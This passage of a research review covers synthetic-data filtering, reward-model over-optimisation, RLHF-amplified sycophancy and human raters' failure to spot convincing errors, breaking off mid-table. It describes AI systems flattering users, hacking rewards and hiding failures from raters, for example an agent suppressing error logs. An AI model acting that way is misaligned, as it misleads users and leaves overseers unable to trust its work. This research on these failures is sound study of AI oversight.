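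This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't have Llama-3 judge the summaries, so it doesn't show that the model is a poor judge of them. Selecting for low perplexity may just favor predictable text. Word overlap is also a weak measure of factual accuracy, since a summary can match nearly every word and still get the one important number wrong.

For graded scores like these, Feng and colleagues redefine φ and ψ as averages weighted by each summary's score. The resulting p* ranked the selectors well, and a developer can calculate it before any training. But the calculation requires reference answers for at least a sample of the data.

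In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch between a model's strength and its usefulness to another model. They fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on text that it and other models had generated without any prompt or filter. Its own text helped most, followed by text from a larger Qwen2.5 model. Text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with different training, helped less, and text from a Llama model often did harm. Likelihood didn't explain the ranking, because the small Qwen model assigned about the same average likelihood to its own text and the Llama text, even though they had opposite effects.

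These results also show that synthetic data sometimes helps without any verification, though the gains were partly temporary. On grade-school mathematics, the improvement peaked early and then faded. The same procedure gave a small Llama model no gains in mathematics or code. Alemohammad and colleagues attribute the gains to abilities already latent in the model, which fits the reweighting account of RLHF.

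### Weak labels with an exact check

Feng and colleagues conclude that a developer can match training on clean data just by ranking good labels above bad ones, which is easier than producing good labels. Their eigenvalue results support this if the labels are ranked by correctness. Llama-3 also produced a ranking, so its result is a reason not to apply the conclusion to rankings in general.

A more optimistic result comes from Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*. They adapt boosting, a classic method that builds an accurate classifier from many weak ones by concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Each round of their procedure has four steps:

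1. The current model writes k answers to every prompt.
2. A quality check keeps the correct answers and identifies the prompts that have none.
3. An outside source, such as a group of people, answers those failed prompts. Only a fraction β of its answers needs to be correct, and nobody has to know which ones.
4. The next model trains on all the data so far, including the new outside answers, right and wrong.

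Amin and colleagues prove that the model's error can fall as low as the developer likes for any β above zero. For example, suppose there are 7,000 prompts, outside answers are correct 10% of the time, and the target error and the weight on outside answers in each round are both 0.05. Their bound then gives 58 rounds with about 170 samples per prompt. The set of failed prompts shrinks by at least a tenth each round, and once the model has a reasonable chance of answering a prompt correctly, the check will find a correct answer among the samples.

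The outside labels can be this poor because the check is perfect. In Feng's terms, φ is 1 and ψ is 0, so p* is 1 and any generator that is sometimes right is good enough. Amin and colleagues assume a check that gives an unambiguous yes or no for every answer, and they leave imperfect filters to future work. They also assume the model can fit its training data exactly. Their claim that curation's requirements are "nearly minimal" therefore applies to the labels, but the requirement on the check is about as strict as it could be.

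They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with 7,000 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Except in the first two rows, the table shows accuracy on test problems after five rounds.

| Training | GSM8K test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model only | 21.9% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% |
| Own answers, no filter | 15.3% |
| Own answers, correct ones only | 37.1% |
| Correct answers plus outside labels for random problems | 42.0% |
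| Correct answers plus outside labels for failed problems | 44.6% |

Performance improved with filtering and declined without it, and the outside labels added several points. Concentrating those labels on failed problems helped a little more. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with only 374 training problems, all the filtered methods had test scores between 31.6% and 33.4%, with no clear winner. The "outside" labels came from another copy of Gemma 2 2B, and Amin and colleagues used the known answers to control how many were correct. The results are good evidence for exact filtering, but they don't test a filter that makes mistakes.

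### Noisy checks over many rounds

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied imperfect checks under reinforcement learning. Their model uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If p is again the share of wrong answers, it changes over time as

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)², where J = φ − ψ

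Here η is a learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether correct answers become more or less common. If the check accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only slows the process. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, correct ones disappear. If the rates are equal, the share of correct answers stays the same on average.

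The generator's initial error rate doesn't affect this limit, as long as it sometimes gives a correct answer. This is compatible with Feng's threshold. With the fairly good selector from above (φ = 0.9, ψ = 0.3) and a generator that is wrong 80% of the time, each round triples the odds of a correct answer. A model that reproduces its training mixture therefore goes from 20% accuracy to 43%, 69% and 87% in three rounds. A classifier that adopted the majority label after the first round would have been wrong every time.

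Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks and corrupting the rewards at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But this noise was artificial and did not depend on each answer's content. The errors of a real check usually do, because a check that lacks a test case accepts the same bug every time.

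*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined false positives that occur naturally in weak test suites. These suites still had a positive J and, as the theory predicts, wrong programs didn't become more common overall. But in some runs, the share of false positives stayed flat instead of falling. Close to half of the reward that leaked to wrong programs went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated in particular tasks. A check can therefore have a positive average J and still fail on certain problems, where more training reinforces the error.

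### Convergence to the verifier's beliefs

Yi and colleagues analyse a verifier whose errors are systematic. The model estimates the true coefficients θ* of a linear equation, generates data from its estimate, and retrains on the data the verifier accepts. The verifier uses its own estimate θ_c of the coefficients and accepts data points close enough to what θ_c predicts. The distance between θ_c and θ* is the verifier's bias.

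In one round, discarding implausible points removes some of the random error in the model's first estimate, but it also biases the remaining points towards θ_c. Retraining helps if the reduction in random error outweighs this bias, which is likely when the verifier is nearly right and the original data was scarce.

Over many rounds, the estimate converges to the verifier's belief, θ_c. Yi and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between the two shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise that vanishes as the synthetic datasets grow. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit, so the model converges to the truth only if the verifier has no bias.

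Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model's first estimate is 8. If each round halves the model's distance to 11, its estimates run 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A developer who stopped after two rounds would see only the improvement. With the same verifier, a model that started at 10.2 would get worse from the first round.

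The experiments support the parts of the theory they test. In a simulated regression with a biased verifier, 60 rounds of retraining brought the estimate to the verifier's assumed values instead of the true ones. For handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real pictures and kept the 10% of its output that a separate verifier network rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, its FID, an error score for generated images, was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. But the verifier was also trained on 60,000 real pictures, and with verifiers trained on fewer, image quality leveled off early or declined.

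Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 135 million parameters on news summaries for 15 rounds. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The selector compared each summary with a human reference, so the experiment can't show a language model drifting towards a verifier's mistaken beliefs. The evidence for that claim is still mostly their regression theory and simulation, and they acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model to converge to.

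This result appears to conflict with Rad's, in which any positive J leads to perfect accuracy. The results differ because Rad's model fixes φ and ψ for all answers of each type. In the example above, the verifier favours the more accurate of two estimates while both are between 8 and 10, because the one closer to 11 is also closer to 10. Past 10, it favours the less accurate one.

### Why stricter selection can hurt

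Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, also study regression, with a verifier that accepts an answer only if it is within δ of the true value. A smaller δ makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. It can also skew them towards questions that the original model already answered well, from which it learns little.

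When training updates only some of a model's parameters, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do, the error can fall and then rise again as δ shrinks, because errors in the frozen parameters still affect which samples pass. Strict checking works much better when training updates all the parameters and there are enough accepted samples. If the generator's answers vary by an amount σ that is large compared with δ, the part of the error inherited from the original model is multiplied by about (δ/σ)⁴, or roughly 1/16 when δ is half of σ.

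Some randomness in generation is useful for the same reason. When a model's answers vary, some are closer to the truth by chance, and selection moves the model towards them. Selection can't do this if the model gives nearly the same answer every time, because the verifier can only accept or reject the same error.

The difficulty of the selected samples also matters. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extends Feng's setting to selectors that judge both correctness and difficulty, and replaces the all-or-nothing result with exact error curves for limited data. When the selector is excellent and data is plentiful, it is best to keep hard examples from a strong generator and easy examples from a weak one.

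The same switch appeared on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Keeping easy examples worked better when the labelling model had learned from 160,000 pictures, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. In repeated rounds of training a model on its own labels, accuracy declined with all the examples but held steady with only the hard ones. The same pretrained model had produced and selected the labels, so steady accuracy is probably the most one could expect.

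Dohmatob and colleagues also use the theory to explain results from mathematical reasoning. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, a model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for one trained on the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest AIME questions, a model trained on a million examples scored 64.9%, and one trained on a thousand scored 28.4%. Dohmatob and colleagues argue that the base model is a strong generator for typical problems and a weak one for the hardest. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after the results were known, and the results come from other groups' training runs, which differed in more than the amount of data.

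### When a preference counts as a check

These formulas apply unchanged when people or a reward model select outputs by preference. The selector's choices only have to correlate with correctness, and can be made without knowledge of the correct answer. For example, people who like clear working may well favour correct proofs, because muddled proofs are more often wrong.

But φ and ψ depend on the samples the selector sees. Take, for example, a detector used to filter out machine-written text. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) models such a detector by its two error rates. For the best possible detector, the share of real text it keeps minus the share of synthetic text it keeps equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. As the generator's text gets closer to real text, even this detector becomes less able to separate them.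 Such a detector also doesn't select for truth, since people write false sentences too.

When human preferences select the training data, the selection changes the samples that later models produce. Suppose a model gives correct answers 50% of the time, clumsy wrong answers 45% of the time and persuasive wrong answers 5% of the time. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the clumsy wrong ones and 95% of the persuasive wrong ones. Each new model reproduces the approved answers, and the raters' approval rates stay the same.

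| Rounds | Accuracy | False positive rate (ψ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18.5% |
| 1 | 83% | 54% |
| 3 | 89% | 94% |
| 10 | 85% | 95% |
| 20 | 77% | 95% |

At the start, p* is 0.83, and by Feng's measure the raters are better than the fairly good selector above. Accuracy jumps in the first round because the raters remove most of the clumsy errors. After three rounds, nearly all the remaining errors are persuasive ones, which the raters approve slightly more often than correct answers. J is now negative, and accuracy starts to fall. In experiments, Wen and colleagues found that real raters' false positive rates rose after RLHF.

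A developer who measured φ and ψ only on the first model's output would have concluded that these raters were reliable. The developer must repeat the measurement on each new model's answers, and must have a way to determine which answers are correct without relying on the same raters' approval.

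## How small errors in a learned reward grow under optimisation

The raters in the last example approved persuasive errors only slightly more often than correct answers, but repeated selection amplified that difference and lowered accuracy. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect in a single run, so a reward model that is nearly right on average can still make a policy less accurate.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how optimisation amplifies one kind of error, sycophancy. They define it as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied, and measure it as the average chance that a model endorses the false belief in prompts that contain one. A wrong answer to a neutral question doesn't count, because the prompt contains no false belief to agree with.

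### When training makes a model more agreeable

In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think so but aren't sure. The correct answer is no. Suppose raters choose an agreeable "yes" 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeable answer's reward is then log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher than the correct answer's. If the starting model gives the agreeable answer 10% of the time, the odds of that answer are 1 to 9. The closed-form solution multiplies those odds by e^(0.20/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 0.1 and 55 at β = 0.05.

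| Share of raters choosing the agreeable answer | Reward gap | Model agrees at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +0.20 | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

In the first row, a nearly even preference turns a model that is right nine times in ten into one that is usually wrong. In the last row, the same training almost eliminates the error. Because RLHF has no built-in tendency towards flattery, the comparison data determine which way the model moves, and the optimisation pressure determines how far.

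Best-of-n sampling is even more sensitive to a small gap, because it uses only the order of the scores. With 16 candidates and a reward model that always ranks the agreeable answer higher, the user sees that answer 81% of the time, whether the gap is 0.001 or 0.20.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the accuracy formula for repeated selection also gives the change in agreement, with agreement in place of correctness and e^(r/β) in place of e^r. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They add that a model confident in its knowledge is largely safe, because the covariance is small when nearly all its answers agree with each other. That is true at a fixed β, but stronger optimisation (a lower β) overcomes it. In the example, a model that starts at 1% agreement still reaches 36% at β = 0.05.

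When optimisation is weak, whether the model shifts towards agreeing or correcting answers depends only on which group has the higher average reward. That depends on how raters compare answers from one group with answers from the other. If Bradley-Terry describes the raters exactly, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in such a pair, averaged over the pairs the starting model would produce.

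The average log-odds can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the correct answer 60% of the time, and the rest are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction on average. But training removes the crude answers, and the other agreeing answers still score about 0.41 above the correct one. From a 10% start, agreement rises to 13% at β = 1 and 85% at β = 0.1. The average gap correctly predicts whether agreement rises or falls only when β is above about 10, where training changes very little.

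Real votes may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which case the preference for agreement must be large enough to outweigh the misfit. If all win rates lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is off by two percentage points on average, the theorem guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement only if the log-odds of that preference exceed 0.22. A 55% preference has log-odds of about 0.20, which is just too low.

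Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture, but don't test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a bias towards length can arise in a similar way. Informative answers tend to be longer, and a tired rater may just assume that longer is better, which strengthens the correlation between length and preference that the reward model then learns.

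### How often public reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the tilt is by adding a user's wrong guess, or a challenge to the model's first answer, to factual questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the share was similar for all three reward models.

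They next applied best-of-n sampling to a different model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the reward's bias, measured on one model's responses, predicted how another model's would change. They also found more sycophancy in a public model after reinforcement learning than before it, but they didn't train either version themselves, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause.

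The 30–40% figure is less certain. The two sets of instructions probably changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding to an encouraging style. Some prompts are also odd tests of accuracy, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

Even so, the figure shows how a reward can be right more often than not and still raise the error rate. Suppose raters prefer the correct answer 55% of the time on 65% of questions, and the agreeable wrong answer 55% of the time on the other 35%. The model starts with a 10% error rate on every question. Its overall error rate is 17% at β = 0.1 and 30% at β = 0.05. The overall rate rises because errors can fall by at most ten percentage points on the questions where the reward is right, but can rise by up to ninety on the others.

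### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = max(0, β · log(average of e^(r/β) for agreeing answers / average of e^(r/β) for correcting answers))

In the muscle example, λ is 0.20, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 10%. The resulting policy is the closest to ordinary RLHF, in KL divergence, of all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. The penalty does not remove the sycophancy the starting model already had. Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so they also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief.

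They didn't train a model with the correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found less sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy under optimisation may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false, because otherwise the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The method therefore depends on some of the knowledge that was missing from the preference data.

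### How over-optimisation was first measured

A real reward model has many errors besides overrating agreement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured their combined effect. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of these to fit smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

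The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Here a sets the early gains and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel them. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

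The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers in the comparison data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to errors of this kind. Random noise alone would not explain it. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, only half of any apparent gain is real, but the gold score still rises with the proxy.

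The problem remains without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve seen in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length did not fix the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

### Larger models and more comparisons

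In Gao and colleagues' experiments, b shrank steadily as the proxy grew, so larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, fits this pattern. It applied the same RLHF recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy trained with the smallest raised its score largely by writing longer answers. Length stayed much more stable with the largest, and accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was about 3% higher. The choice of reward model changed results on code benchmarks by less than 1%.

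Yet the bias towards agreement was about as common in a 7-billion-parameter reward model as in one with 0.4 billion. These results are compatible because a larger reward model can predict the raters' preferences better and be less likely to overrate padded answers, but still reproduce the raters' mistake if they favour a wrong answer.

The effect of policy size is less well studied. Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares this with earlier findings that more capable agents often exploit a flawed reward more. In vision-language models, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less exploitation at larger sizes, but the lowest rate it recorded, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward, was still 11.9%. The direction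 of the effect probably depends on whether a capable model can more easily find the reward's errors or avoid them.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of that many random draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average. The KL budget limits how selective the policy can be, and raising it far above log(pM) adds risk without adding information.

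They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score grew roughly in proportion to the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted almost as well. If p is ignored, the square-root rule implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the peak gold score by about 40% and justify roughly twice the KL budget.

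The pattern held even when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. But this noise was most common where two answers were close in quality, and the better answer was always more likely to be preferred. Such noise averages out with enough data, but the 55% preference for "yes" in the muscle example would not.

### Ensembles and early stopping

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common rules: take the average, take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty that grows as the scores diverge. It instead proposes a single reward model that outputs a probability distribution over scores, so that the reward directly includes uncertainty.

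These methods assume that the reward models disagree where they are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement was only weakly related to error, apparently because all the reward models came from the same pretrained model. Ensembles work better when their members differ in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning, but pretraining several models takes far more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less compute, such as one shared network with several output layers, though sharing more of the network presumably makes the errors less independent.

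Pretraining the reward models independently would not remove an error in the votes either. If five reward models all learn that "yes" scores 0.20 higher than "no", their average and their minimum both preserve the gap, and there is no disagreement about it to penalise.

Early stopping limits the damage if the developer knows when to stop. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, training with a KL penalty gave the same gold score at a given KL divergence as training without one, so the penalty acted like early stopping and did not make the reward more reliable. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Finding the point where the gold score peaks requires having that score, which a developer working with real people doesn't. Some errors have no peak because accuracy falls from the first step, as in the muscle example.

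### What comparisons cannot reveal

All these remedies assume that the raters saw enough to judge the behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what happened, such as users who rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it read. In the paper's model, the rater forms a belief about what they didn't see and compares the expected value of each option under that belief. If comparisons are unlimited and what happened determines what the rater sees, RLHF then maximises how good the behaviour looks to the rater instead of how good it is.

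The gap between how good a policy looks to raters and how good it is equals their average overestimate minus their average underestimate. If RLHF finds a policy that looks better than the truly best one but performs worse, this gap must be larger for that policy, so the raters overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the policy gives up real performance to make its good work visible. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) likewise states that a worse policy can look optimal only if the evaluation error more than makes up for its loss in true performance. Neither result requires the policy to intend to deceive.

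In both of their examples, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. In the first, a failed installation prints an error unless the agent hides it. A log with no message could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried. If the rater thinks it likely enough that the agent never tried, hiding errors earns the most reward. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message, so a suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print long logs that the rater would prefer not to read.

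A developer who knew exactly what the raters believed could correct for only some of this. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer can infer only the average value of those two cases from the votes, weighted by the rater's belief. If the rater thinks the cases are equally likely, adding 10 points to one and subtracting 10 from the other changes no vote, so collecting more comparisons would not help the developer recover the two values. In the second example, no such hidden change is possible, so the votes determine the value of every outcome up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that in cases like this, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

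The correction was tested on four toy cases with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. One of the three successes was attributed to luck, because in theory the votes left the result undetermined. To use the correction outside toy cases, the developer would have to know what each rater believes, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated system.

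Later papers look for more practical versions. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests fitting the reward model only to what the raters saw. If its training data also includes errors that were hidden from raters who approved the response, it may learn that people approve of hidden errors. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Raters who see the whole exchange can still misjudge what will happen if the user follows the advice. *RLHS* (2025) therefore collects feedback after simulating the consequences, which helps to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

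### What it would take for the reward to track correctness

Amplification works just as well in favour of correct answers, so a modest preference for them is enough. If access to sources led raters to choose "no" 60% of the time in the muscle example, training at β = 0.1 would cut the wrong answer's frequency from 10% to 0.2%. Random mistakes by raters average out, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the answers they have judged, and fresh labels update the reward model as the policy's answers change. A learned reward can track correctness under these conditions, but each is expensive to meet.

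Raters need enough information on every kind of question, because even if most of them favour the truth on most topics, that does not prevent errors on the others. For each comparison, they need time, sources and often expertise. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive, fully informed judgements with many cheap ones, which reduces the cost but still requires some fully informed judgements.

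A strong KL penalty limits improvement as well as harm. At β = 1, the error rate rises only from 10% to 12% when raters slightly favour the wrong answer, but it also falls only to 8% when they slightly favour the correct one.

Fresh labels have diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b · d · log k to the final gold score. Going from eight rounds to sixteen therefore adds only as much as going from one to two, but takes eight extra rounds of labelling instead of one. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same throughout. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues, who also found smaller gains in later rounds of repeated RLHF.

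New labels can correct the reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, but they don't correct the raters' own mistakes. If raters still choose the wrong answer, "yes", 55% of the time, each new reward model learns the same reward gap of 0.20 in its favour. When each round's KL penalty is measured from the latest policy, one round at β = 0.1 raises the probability of the wrong answer from 10% to 45%, and a second round with new labels raises it to 86%.

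## Experiments on whether human raters can tell correct answers from convincing ones

The 55% preference for a wrong answer in the muscle example was invented. To find out how often real raters make such mistakes, researchers have compared raters' judgments with a more careful check of the same outputs. Early experiments tested whether an assertive tone or agreement with the user sways raters. A later one tested whether RLHF itself makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot, and its results are now disputed.

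### Assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what a single quality score measures. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly from four language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, a repetition or a refusal to answer.

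They then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual mistakes and distortions of the source text lowered it much less, even though this analysis counted only the mistakes that crowdworkers had noticed. Raters also agreed with each other less about factual mistakes than about refusals, which are easier to spot (0.64 compared with 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

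Hosking and colleagues paired some texts with the wrong request to test whether raters were paying attention. A summary of the wrong article is irrelevant, but its statements may still be true, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Raters still marked these texts down for factual mistakes. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their answers to specific questions.

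In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to tell the models to answer authoritatively or cautiously, or in complex or simple language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers caught fewer factual mistakes overall than the researchers did, and they missed more when the tone was assertive.

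Crowdworkers found more factual mistakes in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language hardly changed the crowdworkers' estimates of factual mistakes, although the researchers found fewer mistakes in the complex texts.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Good answers may also sound more assured, so this doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores. The comparison with the researchers' own labels is better evidence of a bias, though they concede that those labels may not be strictly unbiased either. They also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. They call this finding preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

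### Agreeable answers

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 labelled each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A regression on these labels predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

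No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest features, and truthfulness also helped. A six-point shift from an even split gives a 56% preference, close to the one in the muscle example, so an effect this size could matter a great deal under strong optimisation.

But users are often right, and this regression did not separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the Anthropic data and two other datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate. These datasets therefore seem to encourage unwarranted agreement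 in some cases, depending on the topic, the user and the labelling instructions, rather than flattery in general.

In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared an agreeable reply with a bare correction and with a correction that explained why the user was wrong. To make the agreeable replies persuasive, they selected each one from 4,096 candidates using best-of-n sampling.

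The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored replies that agreed with a misconception higher than corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing replies still scored higher 45% of the time. The missing explanation therefore accounts for much of the 95% figure.

Five crowdworkers then compared each agreeable reply with the explained correction, without internet access or other fact-checking tools. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the false belief, so flattery is an unlikely cause of their mistakes. They probably couldn't tell which of two confident explanations was true.

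Sharma and colleagues also tested how often the reward model picked a truthful reply when it had many replies to choose from. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, a selector that always preferred the truth found a truthful reply about 75% of the time, while the Claude 2 reward model picked one about 25% of the time. The reward model therefore ranked a sycophantic reply highest in about two-thirds of the cases where a truthful one was available.

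### Training against hurried raters

In both experiments, the researchers instructed models to write the misleading outputs. Wen and colleagues asked whether models trained with RLHF would produce such outputs without being instructed to. Their study, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, used 150 hours of human evaluation on two tasks with known correct answers.

The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read.

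The second task was programming, with problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. Evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, after a training phase. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20, all students with Python experience. They excluded people who cheated, were careless or blindly agreed with the model, and they paid more for correct verdicts. These evaluators were probably more careful than typical crowdworkers.

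They trained models of 7 billion parameters with three different rewards:

- **General reward model (reading).** This model learned from 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' responses.
- **Task-specific reward model (reading).** This one learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier experiment on the same dataset.
- **Two easiest tests (programming).** There were too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

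The programming reward imitates what evaluators did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between the evaluators' verdicts and true correctness.

Evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions per task from the models before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them.

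| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
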